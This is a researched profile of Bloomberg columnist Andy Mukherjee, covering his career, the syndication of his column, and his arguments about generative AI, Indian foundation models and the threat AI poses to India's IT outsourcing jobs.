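# Andy Mukherjee: his career, his Bloomberg column and his writing on generative AI

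## Career, column and syndication

Andy Mukherjee is a Bloomberg opinion columnist who writes about industrial companies and financial services in Asia. Newspapers and websites from Taipei to Dubai reprint his column. He writes most often about India, and his usual subjects are banks, payments, tycoons and economic policy. Since 2023 he has also written repeatedly about generative AI and what it could do to India's software exporters.

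### The career record

Most of the public information about Mukherjee's career comes from the short notes that publishers print under his columns. One of the fullest is on the International Growth Centre's *Andy Mukherjee* page. The centre, a research organisation at the London School of Economics, lists him as a contributor to a panel on financing development in India, held in New Delhi in September 2019. It describes him as a former columnist for Reuters Breakingviews, the financial commentary arm of Reuters, who also worked for The Straits Times of Singapore, the Indian business channel ET NOW and Bloomberg News. The Indian broadcaster NDTV printed the same list in June 2023 under *Bengaluru Should Listen To Sam Altman's Advice On AI* (2023). The Taipei Times printed a shorter list in December 2024, which omits ET NOW and names Reuters rather than Breakingviews. The two lists are compatible,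 but neither includes dates.

Both versions list Bloomberg News last. If they start with the latest job, as such notes often do, Mukherjee began at Bloomberg News, then worked at ET NOW, The Straits Times and Breakingviews before returning to Bloomberg. This sequence is a guess based on the order in which the employers are listed. His years at the first three employers remain unknown.

Bylines give firmer evidence for the later stages of his career. On 5 December 2012 The Business Times, a Singapore daily, ran a column by "Andy Mukherjee, Reuters Breakingviews". The *Andy Mukherjee* archive of Business Standard, an Indian business daily, has a run of short, punning pieces from April to July 2013, and the paper was still carrying them in April 2015. The listings don't name an agency, but these are very probably Breakingviews columns too, because one entry from June 2013 is headed "Japan index",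 the name of a running Breakingviews feature. Business Today's *Andy Mukherjee* page has a byline dated 22 May 2015.

By 14 October 2016, NDTV was crediting him to "Bloomberg Gadfly", a commentary service. *Hughes to join Bloomberg Gadfly* (Roush, 2016) quotes a report that Bloomberg launched the service in November 2015. He therefore probably moved to Bloomberg between May 2015 and October 2016, and no earlier than November 2015 if Gadfly was his first post there. By July 2019, NDTV was crediting him to "Bloomberg Opinion", and he has kept that title since.

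The sources do not specify where Mukherjee works, but two of his columns carry Singapore datelines. The 2012 Business Times column was about a company on the Singapore exchange, so its dateline may only mark the place of the story. The October 2016 column, printed in the Indian business daily Mint, is stronger evidence because it was about software firms in India. He was filing from Singapore in 2016 and probably in 2012, but the datelines do not show where he lives now.

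### What the column does

That 2012 issue of The Business Times covered the same event in a news report and in Mukherjee's column, which shows how a columnist's job differs from a reporter's. The commodity trader Olam was under attack from Muddy Waters, a short-seller, meaning an investor that bets on share prices falling. Olam had announced that it would raise about US$1.2 billion from investors. Two staff reporters led the front page with more than 1,100 words on the market's reaction and on Olam's earlier insistence that it did not need the money. Mukherjee judged the deal in 419 words on page 4. He thought it would build confidence and squeeze the short-sellers, who lose money and may have to buy shares back if the price rises. He then asked how relying on shareholders for support could answer Muddy Waters' longer-term doubts.

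Breakingviews sells this kind of writing. In a notice below *Demise of India's IT firms is greatly exaggerated*, it says its columnists "crunch the numbers" and "express a clear view" in pieces that take a couple of minutes to read. Bloomberg built Gadfly along similar lines. Roush (2015), in *Bloomberg, Micklethwait ready new commentary and analysis service*, cited a report that people familiar with the project compared it to Breakingviews and the Financial Times' Lex column. Gadfly pieces ran to between 400 and 800 words and reached subscribers on the Bloomberg terminal, the company's paid data service, 15 minutes before they went online, according to Talking Biz News' *How a business reporter became hooked on covering M&A*. This priority for readers with money at stake helps to explain why so many of Mukherjee's columns start with a company's results or a central bank's decision and end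 with a verdict. Bloomberg and the newspapers that take the column print disclaimers stating that the opinions are his own.

Mukherjee often writes about money, especially digital currency. According to the summary on The Japan Times' *Andy Mukherjee* page, he argued in November 2021 that Singapore was declining to issue electronic cash because it would probably succeed, with awkward consequences for the city's financial stability. In November 2024 he wrote that rising wealth in Asia would shield the region's banks from American tariffs, since they were moving from trade finance into managing rich people's money. In February 2025 he wrote about Singapore's joint bid with the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor to attract supply chains that companies were moving out of China.

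Mukherjee also writes regularly about tycoons, and he covered the Indian industrialist Gautam Adani before a New York short-seller's attack on Adani's group became world news in January 2023. On 17 June 2021 NDTV ran his column on reports that three Mauritius-based funds, with most of their money in Adani's companies, had had their accounts frozen. The headline was that Adani needed investors "Who At Least Have A Website". At the end of January 2023 he wrote about the group's 413-page rebuttal to the short-seller. More recent columns on NDTV deal with Bollywood's decline (December 2025), a strike by more than 200,000 delivery riders (January 2026) and the danger to India's exports and public finances from conflict in Iran (March 2026).

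Mukherjee's outlook is easiest to see in his column on the death of Manmohan Singh in December 2024. Singh opened up India's economy as finance minister in the early 1990s and was prime minister for a decade from 2004. Mukherjee wrote in the column, which the Taipei Times reprinted, that Singh embodied hope for "my generation of Indians". Singh had given them "a strong belief that a market economy would work" for the majority in small towns and villages as well as for an elite in New Delhi and Mumbai, and that with education and hard work they would live far better than their parents.

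Much of the rest of the obituary is about disappointment. Mukherjee writes that the promise began to fray in Singh's own second term, when well-connected businessmen borrowed excessively from state-owned banks. He is harsher on Singh's successor, Narendra Modi, and on the return of protectionist trade policy. He blames Modi's overnight ban on 86 percent of the country's currency in 2016 for damaging growth. India may be the world's fifth-largest economy, he writes, but its income per head was about US$2,500 against South Korea's US$35,000, though South Korea was as poor as India in the 1960s. So he believes in markets, and thinks that both the state and a few large companies have kept India from having a proper one. These themes were in his column well before the obituary. In January 2022, NDTV ran his complaint that India had signed 11 trade agreements under Singh and none under Modi.

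### Syndication

Most of his readers outside the financial industry don't need to open Bloomberg to read his column, because other publications reprint it under licence, an arrangement called syndication. NDTV states under his June 2023 column that the text comes from a syndicated feed and that its staff have not edited it "except for the headline". The same column can therefore appear under a different title in each outlet.

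The October 2016 column on software firms is the best-documented case. It was a mock obituary for India's software services industry, written after two of its biggest companies reported poor results. *Indian IT may not be on its deathbed yet* (Mishra, 2016) gives what appears to be Bloomberg's own headline. NDTV and the South African site TechCentral both ran the piece. A copy of Mint's version survives on a public mailing list, with the newspaper's web address and its headline, *Indian software dies at 17 from failure to grasp future*. The copy has no byline, but the text matches TechCentral's almost word for word. A reply signed "srs" dates the posting to 15 October.

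| Outlet | Headline | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, as Mishra quotes it | Death of a Technology Star | 14 October 2016 or just before |
| NDTV | Indian Software Died Today, Look At TCS, Infy | 14 October 2016 |
| TechCentral | India's hi-tech boom turns to bust | 14 October 2016 |
| Mint | Indian software dies at 17 from failure to grasp future | by 15 October 2016 |

TechCentral credited the piece to "Agency Staff", so anyone searching for Mukherjee's name would miss it. The wording also differs slightly between outlets. TechCentral's version cites an analysis by "India's Livemint online newspaper", while Mint's cites "an analysis from Mint".

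Headlines can also change what a column appears to claim. The headline on Business Standard's *Andy Mukherjee* page for 5 December 2022 is a flat forecast that becoming "the next China" would not save India from a slowdown in 2023. NDTV's headline that day, for what looks like the same column, was a question about how safe India's economy was. Another column appeared at Bloomberg on 9 June 2024, according to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *For an AI Lesson, India Must Look Back* (2024). Business Standard reprinted it as *Here's why India should look back 300 years to learn a lesson*, rewording the title without changing its meaning. The Bengaluru newspaper Deccan Herald also carried the column.

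The dates on reprints of Mukherjee's columns vary more than the headlines do. The Japan Times dates "Banking could go the way of news publishing" 6 June 2022. The same title is near the bottom of the *Andy Mukherjee* page of Asharq Al-Awsat, a pan-Arab daily, below a column on the sale of Air India that other outlets ran in October 2021. If that page runs from newest to oldest, as the items with known dates suggest, the Japan Times reprint came about eight months late. The *Andy Mukherjee* page of Gulf News, a Dubai newspaper, has no dates. Reprints also keep phrases such as "on Thursday night", in the Singh column, even when they appear later. The earliest recorded date is therefore the best one to use for any of his arguments, and the wording of a reprint's headline is poor evidence of what he thinks.

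Editors also choose which columns to take, so Mukherjee appears as a writer on Asian finance in The Japan Times and as a critic of the Indian economy on NDTV. Only five of the 20 columns on The Japan Times' page, dated November 2021 to February 2025, are plainly about India, compared with 18 of the 20 on NDTV's page, dated December 2022 to March 2026. NDTV's page has nothing between February 2024 and October 2025, though he was writing steadily for other outlets at the time.

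### The Indian IT services industry

The Indian IT services firms in that mock obituary recur in his work on AI. Such firms, of which Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) and Infosys are among the largest, write and maintain software for companies abroad, typically banks, manufacturers and retailers, using staff based mostly in India. In his 2016 column, Mukherjee traces the industry's birth to the "Y2K bug", the fear that old programs which stored years as two digits would fail at the start of 2000. Correcting them meant going through code line by line, and India had plenty of engineers who would do that cheaply. Sramana Mitra, an entrepreneur and writer, says more cautiously that the industry "started gaining momentum" with that work.

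The margin comes from labour-cost arbitrage, or doing work where wages are lower than in the client's country. Mitra estimated in about 2008 that the cost advantage of moving work to India had shrunk from at least six to one to three to one at best. For example, if a job costs a client $60 at home, at six to one it costs $10 in India. A vendor can then charge $30, halving the client's bill and keeping $20 for overheads and profit. At three to one the job costs $20, so the same price leaves the vendor only $10. The vendor can make up for the thinner margin by selling more hours, but that takes more people. Revenue and staff therefore tend to grow together, and anything that cuts the hours in a job threatens the growth of both.

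Mukherjee has long seen this dependence on headcount as the weak point. In 2016 he used Mint's analysis to compare the "digital" work of the Indian vendors TCS, Infosys and Wipro with that of the consultancy Accenture. The three had "1.5 times more" workers on it and 40% less revenue, so he concluded that each Indian employee was 25% as efficient. This calculation works only if "1.5 times more" means two and a half times as many, since 60% of the revenue divided by 250% of the staff is 24%. Even then, revenue per worker is a rough measure of efficiency, because a firm that competes on low prices will earn less per worker than an expensive rival even if its staff are just as good.

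Published figures for the industry's size are hard to compare. Nasscom, the industry's association, expected IT and related services to employ 4 million people in 2008 and to account for 7% of India's gross domestic product, according to Mitra. Mishra put the workforce at three to four million in 2016, with annual exports of more than $110 billion. Mukherjee wrote of a $250 billion industry with 5 million workers in the June 2024 column, and of 6 million code-writing jobs in a later column carried by the Indian site ThePrint. The estimates probably differ in whom they count. Including call centres and other back-office work can raise a total, and the $110 billion covers only exports.

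A columnist on Asian companies and finance can hardly avoid India's IT services industry. TCS and Infosys report to shareholders every quarter, their business depends on the budgets of Western banks, and they are among the biggest private employers of Indian graduates. Mukherjee was writing about them long before ChatGPT. In June 2013 he took the return of Infosys's founder as a sign of how deep the company's troubles were, and in October 2022 he warned that consulting firms were moving into Indian vendors' business while European clients prepared to cut spending.

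In the 2016 obituary, Mukherjee named robotics and artificial intelligence as threats to the vendors' "labour-intensive business", though he acknowledged that the worry might prove as exaggerated as Y2K. Mohandas Pai, a former Infosys executive, replied the next day on NDTV's website that the industry had not died. Pai was right about that, since the industry had 5 million workers according to Mukherjee's own 2024 column.

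## How generative AI entered the column, and the case for Indian models

Mukherjee began writing about generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request, in his column after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. His earliest column known to discuss the technology at length ran on NDTV on 30 June 2023.

### The theme's arrival

A column from three months earlier, "Bengaluru Reads Your X-Ray. Chennai May Train Your Doctor", is about virtual reality and does not mention AI, though its title might suggest that it does. Mukherjee put on a headset and practised pricking a patient's finger, using software from MediSim VR, a Chennai start-up that trains medical students. He uses the phrase "training data", but seems to mean records of how the students performed.

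In his April column, Mukherjee complained that India's software industry was still fixated on outsourced services and had produced few well-known products. MediSim's founders had done outsourced work themselves, but decided to build a product rather than become another services firm. Mukherjee expected others to follow. In June he applied the same view of products and services to AI, and was much gloomier.

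AI is a regular theme in Mukherjee's column but far from the main one. He writes frequently, and gave at least five columns to AI between June 2023 and January 2026, including one that drew a lesson from India's textile workers and one on the outsourcing firms. Syndicated lists are a poor guide to how often he writes about any subject. NDTV's list of 20 columns has only one that is plainly about AI, the June 2023 piece. Another, from December 2025, starts from the world's worry about AI but is about India's 12-hour working day. The list omits his AI columns of February and November 2025, which other outlets carried. Business Standard's list, as it stood in April 2026, had nothing newer than the virtual-reality column, although the paper had reprinted one of his columns on AI in June 2024.

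### The June 2023 argument

Mukherjee wrote that ChatGPT had set Chinese technology companies racing to build rivals, while India's start-ups were short of money and credibility. That left the big outsourcers, which had the cash to lead, but he thought their approach to AI was defensive and aimed mostly at calming investors. TCS had argued in its annual report for 2022–23 that cheaper code had always meant more code. When three lines of the programming language C replaced 30 lines of the older assembly language, mass layoffs did not follow and programmers wrote far more software. Outsourcing also lowered the price of business software, but clients bought more of it, so their budgets held up.

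This reply works only if clients order enough extra work to make up for the hours saved. If a tool halves the hours each job takes, they must order twice as many jobs to keep the same staff busy. Mukherjee called the reply "phlegmatic" but did not try to refute it. He granted that ChatGPT might cut billing hours, then said this was hardly the point.

Mukherjee briefly considers the future of humanity in this column. He finds the prospect of machines "smarter than any of us" troubling, especially if "evil actors" come to control the algorithms, but he sets these "profound concerns" aside for the "more prosaic" problems of companies buying software. He does not explain how such machines might arise or what anyone should do about them, and he does not return to the danger in his columns of February and November 2025.

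The practical problem was trust. Google's parent company, Alphabet, was warning employees about what they told chatbots, including Google's. Google's researchers had shown that a model can leak details of its training data. Infosys was offering clients a choice of 150 ready-made models, but Mukherjee doubted that a serious business would rely on a publicly available one for critical tasks. He concluded that the outsourcers should train language models from scratch, for themselves and their customers.

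Mukherjee thought India could afford to build its own models. According to his column, Jensen Huang, co-founder of the chipmaker Nvidia, did not consider $10 million an unrealistically low budget for a large model. Abu Dhabi, not widely seen as a producer of technology, had drawn attention with Falcon 40B, a model that its Technology Innovation Institute let businesses use royalty-free.

Mukherjee's argument is weakest where it moves from privacy to building a model from scratch. A bank that does not want to send its data to OpenAI can run somebody else's model on its own machines. By Mukherjee's own account, Infosys already let clients put its 150 models on in-house servers. Falcon also weakens his case, because if anyone can use it commercially for free, a bank can have a private model without TCS training one. And a model that TCS built could leak confidential records just as Google's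 could, if it had learned from them and outsiders could query it.

His evidence on cost is thin. Huang sells the chips that model-builders need, so he benefits if customers believe they can afford to build models. The column gives no figure for what Falcon cost. Mukherjee also mistakenly writes that Falcon was "trained on 40 billion parameters". Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and training sets their values by running text through it. Falcon has 40 billion parameters, but the computing cost rises roughly with that number multiplied by the amount of training text, which can't be worked out from the parameter count.

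### Altman's "hopeless" remark

NDTV's headline urged Bengaluru to listen to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, though the column never mentions him. The headline writer was presumably thinking of an exchange in New Delhi three weeks earlier, on 7 June 2023. Rajan Anandan, a former head of Google in India, asked Altman whether Indian start-ups could build foundation models, the large, broadly trained models that people adapt to many tasks. In Analytics Drift's account, *Sam Altman Says His Remarks About Possibility of Indian Model Like ChatGPT*, Anandan had in mind a team with three very good engineers and $10 million rather than $100 million.

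Altman replied that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models", the technology news site DailyAI reported. He added that they shouldn't try, and that it was their job to try anyway. After an outcry, he complained on Twitter that people had taken the remark out of context. He explained that the question was about competing with OpenAI on $10 million, and protested, "but I still said try!", according to Pradhan on the business site SightsIn Plus. On the same trip he told an audience that "some nationally funded AI effort feels like a good idea", according to Phartiyal (2023), in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says governments should back A.I. research*.

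Mukherjee took up the remark in February 2025, writing that somebody had asked Altman whether an Indian start-up could build a foundation model for $10 million, and that Altman had called the idea "completely hopeless". Bhagat (2023) had already used the same words in *Sam Altman isn’t totally wrong. Five reasons why India lags in innovation*. The omission of "compete with us" matters more than the change from "totally" to "completely", since a team might build a useful model and still have no hope of matching OpenAI's best. Altman drew this distinction himself when he returned to India on 5 February 2025. Storyboard18, an Indian business site, reports him as saying that staying at the frontier was still expensive, but that small models, especially ones that reason step by step, had become "doable".

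Mukherjee attributed Altman's remark to self-interest, reasoning that nobody wants their second-largest market to become a competitor. That is fair, but he had not been as skeptical of Huang. The Bengaluru entrepreneur Umakant Soni was a more sympathetic critic of Altman. In *Is Sam Altman Wrong About India's AI Capabilities?*, Soni (2024) thought Altman had underrated Indian talent but was "spot-on" about how little money India was investing.

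### DeepSeek and the turn to the state

Mukherjee wrote the February 2025 column just after DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, released openly licensed models that by his account had cost a fraction of what OpenAI and Google spent. He still wanted Indian foundation models and still scorned the plan to adapt foreign ones for corporate clients, but he had changed his mind about who should pay. In 2023 he had told TCS and Infosys to build the models. He now wrote that Indian companies were too risk-averse to back research with uncertain payoffs, so the state would have to fund it. The American financial site Advisor Perspectives and the Taipei Times reprinted the column.

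He blamed the outsourcers' priorities. Their existing business still paid large shareholders well through dividends and share buybacks, and they were investing little in anything new. But their caution is partly excusable if, as he expected, progress comes from "hundreds of attempts at model-building, each costing a few million dollars". Most such attempts would fail, and the lessons would help competitors as much as the firm that paid. A board can reasonably decline to fund them even if the country would gain, which is the usual economic argument for public research funding.

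The government had committed $1.2 billion to the India AI Mission, its national programme for models, computing power and training. Mukherjee compared this with a $24 billion subsidy scheme for manufacturers, which was 20 times as large. The approach he recommended could use up the whole AI commitment, since 300 attempts at $4 million each would cost $1.2 billion.

He hoped the return would be jobs and growth. AI coding tools would make a skilled minority of India's 5 million code-writers far more productive and would be bad news for the rest. But if Indian models were cheaper to license than foreign ones, businesses would adopt them sooner, and the resulting surge in efficiency would absorb the displaced workers. This argument depends heavily on Indian models being cheaper. DeepSeek had shown that a good model need not cost billions, but it had also given every Indian company access to a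 cheap foreign one.

The two versions of the column differ on some details. In Advisor Perspectives, India produces more than 2.5 million "graduates and Ph.Ds" a year in science, technology, engineering and medicine. The Taipei Times makes that more than 2.5 million PhDs, which is impossible for a country that awards tens of thousands of doctorates a year. Advisor Perspectives also says the private sector has been "short on intent", while the Taipei Times says it has not. The first version fits the rest of the argument, so the second is probably an editor's mistake, prompted by the next sentence, about the tycoon Mukesh Ambani's plan for the world's largest data centre.

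Both versions give China 47% of the world's top AI talent, America 18% and India 5%. Mukherjee explains India's share by saying that most Indian talent emigrates, but he names no source for the figures. An American share of 18% looks far too low for a count of where leading researchers work. It fits a count of where they took their first degrees, which is how the think tank MacroPolo sorts them in its tracker of AI talent. If the figures come from that tracker, emigration cannot explain India's 5%, because an engineer who studied in Mumbai and moved to California would still count as Indian. The low share would instead reflect how few leading researchers Indian universities produce, which would strengthen his plea for spending on universities.

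His case against adapting foreign models rests mainly on artificial general intelligence, or AGI, by which he means machines that rival human cognitive abilities. He calls progress towards it "inevitable". An outsourcer that builds customised assistants on someone else's model earns its fee because the model cannot do the whole job. Once models handle most programming on their own, the fee disappears and the money goes to the model's owner. India would then be a "permanent importer of AI tools".

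Mukherjee expects OpenAI, DeepSeek or somebody else to reach AGI whatever India does, which also makes the remedy harder. An Indian model that cost a few million dollars and fell well short of theirs would not protect anyone's fee, since clients would buy the better one. If AGI is coming soon, India has to compete near the frontier, which is what Altman was pessimistic about. If it is far off, small Indian models look more useful, but so does the outsourcers' plan to adapt foreign ones.

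By November 2025 Mukherjee wanted the state to put pressure on companies too. In *Amazon’s Layoffs Show How AI Is Coming for India*, Mukherjee (2025) took the number of Chinese models among the world's top 20 as proof that India was doing too little fundamental research. In the full text at Advisor Perspectives (2025), he called on the government to "read the riot act" to outsourcing firms, which "have to halt share buybacks" and invest in AI projects beyond data centres. He proposed generous tax breaks for other companies' research. He does not explain how a ban on buybacks would get cautious managers to innovate when they could hold the cash instead.

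### The case for using other people's models

The best-known opponent of this programme is Nandan Nilekani, co-founder and chairman of Infosys and the architect of Aadhaar, India's digital identity system. "Our goal should not be to build one more LLM [large language model]," he said in Bengaluru in October 2024. He said the "big boys" in Silicon Valley could spend the billions and India would use the results, according to the report reposted as Infinity Compliance's *Let the big boys in the Valley do it*. Inc42's *India Needs To Prioritise Citizen-First AI Models, Says Nandan Nilekani* reports that he said at another event that India's aim was to put the technology in people's hands. He still held this view in August 2026, when he recommended applications in farming, health and education, according to Free Press Journal's *India Can Become Global AI Use-Case Capital, Not Just Chip Hub* (2026).

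Nilekani has an obvious stake in this, since Infosys earns its money by adapting other companies' technology to its clients' needs. In February 2026 it announced a partnership with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. The Core, an Indian business site, likened the move to choosing to be "the jockey, not the horse". But his argument does not depend on his motives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a public conversation with him that month that models were improving faster than companies were adopting them, according to Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026). If slow adoption is the main constraint, another model would do little to help.

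Rahul Matthan, a technology lawyer who writes for Mint, moderated that conversation. Matthan (2025), in *Don't make AI models but make the most of what exists*, began with job cuts at Amazon, as Mukherjee had three weeks earlier, and took the threat to Indian jobs just as seriously, but he disagreed about the remedy. He described India's new research centres, data centres and clusters of AI chips as an "instinctive response", an attempt to catch up. *Not The AI Sovereignty We Want, But The One We Can Get* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, a Bengaluru think tank, takes a position close to Matthan's. It suggests that building every layer of AI at home may be beyond India, and recommends open-source models and wider use instead.

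Supporters of Indian models can reply that a supplier can cut off its customers, a point Mukherjee only hinted at with his phrase about permanent importers. Shaastra's *AI for India* (2026) recounts that in June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models, and that Indian developers and analysts responded by calling for independent AI. Openly released models are safer, because nobody can take back a copy that a company has already downloaded. But Sashikumaar Ganesan, a professor in Bengaluru who is building a model for engineers, told the magazine that the makers of open models may one day stop sharing new ones. The risk of losing access is the strongest argument for Mukherjee's side, and it holds even if Indian models are somewhat worse than American ones, as long as they are good enough to fall back on.

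Shaastra also quotes Manabendra Saharia, a civil engineer at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, who rejects the idea that India must either compete at the frontier or merely adapt foreign models. He says global models trained on satellite data do badly in India, so his laboratory built a small one with Nvidia and is now enlarging it tenfold. Mukherjee gives such projects little attention in his columns. In February 2025 he cited the view of Nilesh Jasani, a Singapore fund manager, that foreign models would soon match any Indian one on local languages and do a lot more.

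### What India has built and paid for

India has since done much of what Mukherjee asked of the state, though on a smaller scale. The cabinet approved the India AI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees over five years. According to *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026), the mission has brought in more than 38,000 GPUs, the chips that train AI models, and rents them to Indian teams for about 65 rupees an hour. Sahdev objects that over 40% of the money goes on computing power, which gets cheaper every year without India's help, while data in Indian languages stays scarce. He rejects the complaint that the mission spends too little.

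The imbalance Mukherjee pointed out has persisted, though the favoured industry is now chips. In July 2026 the cabinet approved 1.27 trillion rupees for semiconductors (Business Today, *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore*, 2026), about 12 times the AI mission's budget.

A week later the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told parliament that the mission had picked 20 proposals for Indian models and granted 9.3 million hours of GPU time to 237 projects, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). That total is puzzlingly small, since 38,000 GPUs would use it up in about ten days. One Bengaluru start-up, Sarvam AI, was due to receive 4,096 of them for six months, according to Wadhwani Foundation's *India’s pragmatic path to large language models (LLMs)*. That alone comes to nearly 18 million hours. Either the minister's figure leaves out some large grants or Sarvam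 got much less than planned.

Sarvam is the most prominent of the builders. The plan was for one model with 70 billion parameters, but the minister's list has two, with 30 billion and 105 billion. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports a $300 million round of private funding that valued the company at $1.5 billion, with the government due a small stake in return for subsidised computing. In August 2026 Sarvam was planning a model with a trillion parameters within six months. That would still be smaller than the top American and Chinese models, according to *印度芯片补贴升级2.0，AI野心遭遇百种方言考验* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网).

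The mission released two more models in early November 2026, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026). On the 26th, the government launched Chariot-1, a language model and a speech generator that a company called Chariot trained from scratch in India. Chariot-1 uses a shared alphabet that maps 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts onto 350 letters. Models read text in chunks called tokens, and users generally pay by the token. The developers report up to 2.5 times fewer tokens on Indian text than with OpenAI's method, and 5% to 8% better performance on Indian languages for the same computing power, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). These gains count against Jasani's prediction, but they do not show that Chariot-1 is better overall than a leading foreign model.

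Indian models may have more trouble competing on price. Mukherjee's hopes for jobs depended on their being cheaper to license, but OpenAI was already selling a subscription in India for less than $5 a month, according to the Phoenix article. The outsourcers have mostly stayed out of building models. Neither TCS nor Infosys was among the builders Vaishnaw singled out in his reply, so Mukherjee was right by 2025 to stop expecting them to lead.

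Vaishnaw borrows from both camps. He has spoken of making India the world's capital of AI applications, much as Nilekani does, while finalising plans for an Indian GPU, according to Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*. The government may also ask defence, aerospace and other critical sectors to favour Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). Indian developers would then gain customers without having to beat OpenAI on price or quality, which would make it harder to tell whether they could compete with it.

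## What AI does to programmers' jobs

Mukherjee wanted India to build its own models partly because he expected foreign ones to take over its programmers' work. He mentioned that danger only in passing in June 2023. He made it the subject of his column of 9 June 2024, where he compared India's software exporters with the textile industry the country lost to machines.

### Spinners, weavers and Ricardo

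Mukherjee took the history from *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, a paper by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), who later shared that year's Nobel prize in economics. The paper traces how machines affected British cotton workers in the late 18th and early 19th centuries. Making cotton cloth takes two main steps, spinning raw cotton into yarn and weaving the yarn into fabric, and spinning changed first.

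| Date | Method | Hours to spin 100 pounds of cotton | Output per hour (hand spinning = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1700s | Hand spinning | over 50,000 | 1 |
| 1780 | Crompton's mule | 2,000 | 25 |
| About 1790 | 100-spindle mule | 1,000 | 50 |
| About 1795 | Power-assisted mule | 300 | 167 |

The cheap yarn increased demand for weavers, and from about 1780 to 1800 weaving was an excellent trade. People could learn it easily and do it at home, and by one account weavers earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. Many former spinners took it up. Then factories installed power looms, and the displaced weavers, unlike the spinners, had no booming trade to move into. A handloom weaver's weekly wage fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, while factory workers earned about 120 throughout.

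The economist David Ricardo lived through both episodes. He told Parliament in 1819 that machines did not reduce the need for workers. In 1821 he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind, and wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work, "there would be no demand for labor". Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' plight probably persuaded him. They acknowledge a milder reading of the chapter, in which Ricardo still expected higher productivity to raise the demand for labour in the long run.

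Mukherjee treats a March 1819 speech about inadequate wages as Ricardo's change of mind, which came about two years later. This small error doesn't affect his main point, that India's technology companies are "stuck on Ricardo 1.0". They assume that new work will appear, as it did for the spinners, but he fears that their staff will end up like the weavers.

### How far the comparison holds

Mukherjee based his account of AI's effect on 2023 research by the consultancy McKinsey, which found that generative AI could cut the time needed to write code by 35% to 45%, and the time for documentation by nearly half. Those coding savings would let a programmer produce about 1.5 to 1.8 times as much code per hour. This is far smaller than a 167-fold gain, and it applies only to part of the job. If writing code takes up 40% of a programmer's week, a 45% saving frees 18% of the week.

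But the 167-fold gain took decades. Between 1780 and 1795, output per hour in spinning rose a little less than sevenfold. At that pace, spinners took three to five years to make the gain that McKinsey found in the first generation of AI coding tools. The tools have improved greatly since. By late 2026, coding agents write and test software, find bugs and move old systems to new platforms, and often finish jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. If an engineer spends one hour instructing and checking an agent on an eight-hour job, output per hour on that job rises eightfold. McKinsey's figures are therefore badly out of date, and Mukherjee was right to call them "just the beginning".

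Such gains need not destroy jobs if TCS was right that clients buy more software as it gets cheaper, and the history of spinning partly supports that view. British spinning factories employed 60,000 people in 1788 and 115,000 in 1820, although each pound of yarn took far less labour, because the market for cotton grew so fast. That count leaves out people who had spun at home and lost that income. In farming, however, machines raised yields enormously but reduced employment because demand for food did not grow as fast, as Arya Roy Bardhan of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, points out in ThePrint's *Why AI hasn’t triggered the predicted white-collar layoffs* (2026).

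The weavers' pay collapsed, but their numbers rose from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820. Power looms can't have caused all of the damage. Britain had only 2,400 of them in 1813, against 212,000 handloom weavers, yet average pay across the cotton industry fell by a quarter between 1806 and 1815. Overcrowding in a trade that almost anyone could enter probably caused much of the early harm. If Indian programmers follow the weavers, the first sign may be stagnant pay for beginners, with mass redundancy coming later or not at all.

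Mukherjee had trouble identifying a modern equivalent of the power loom. He expected it to be hardware, because he accepted the fund manager Nilesh Jasani's view that AI companies could recover their costs only by selling smarter computers and phones. By January 2026 he was worried about "cheap AI subscriptions". The AI agent is a closer match. Optimists had expected programmers to move into writing prompts for AI models, as spinners had moved into weaving, but agents now do much of that work.

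His column also leaves out half of the economists' explanation. An employer's demand for labour depends on what one more worker would add, which can fall even while average output per worker rises. Ten programmers with AI tools may produce what 30 did before, but that gives their employer no reason to hire an eleventh if the tools can handle the next job. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers gain when technology also creates new tasks for people or other industries hire more, provided workers have enough bargaining power to claim a share. They stress that companies and governments choose which kind of technology to develop. Mukherjee asks how shareholders and employees will divide the gains but does not discuss bargaining power. His remedy is for the outsourcers to invest more.

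### The January 2026 column

Mukherjee's latest known column on AI and jobs appeared in Deccan Herald without a date. He must have written it in January 2026, because he says TCS's results for the quarter to December came out "this week", with less than three months of the financial year left.

After Infosys raised its sales forecast and its shares jumped by more than 10%, Mukherjee thought the celebrations might be premature. He first compared revenue forecasts for TCS. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, analysts expected the company to take in about $37 billion in the year to March 2026. By January they expected $29 billion, 22% less. The $8 billion difference is a shortfall against the earlier forecast, not a fall in sales. TCS earns roughly $50,000 per employee, so the shortfall corresponds to about 160,000 jobs, most of which were never created.

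TCS's chief executive, K. Krithivasan, wanted TCS to become the world's largest AI-led technology services company. Its AI services were bringing in $1.8 billion a year, about 6% of revenue. Mukherjee suggested that investors were telling Krithivasan he "doesn't need 582,000 employees" to reach that goal.

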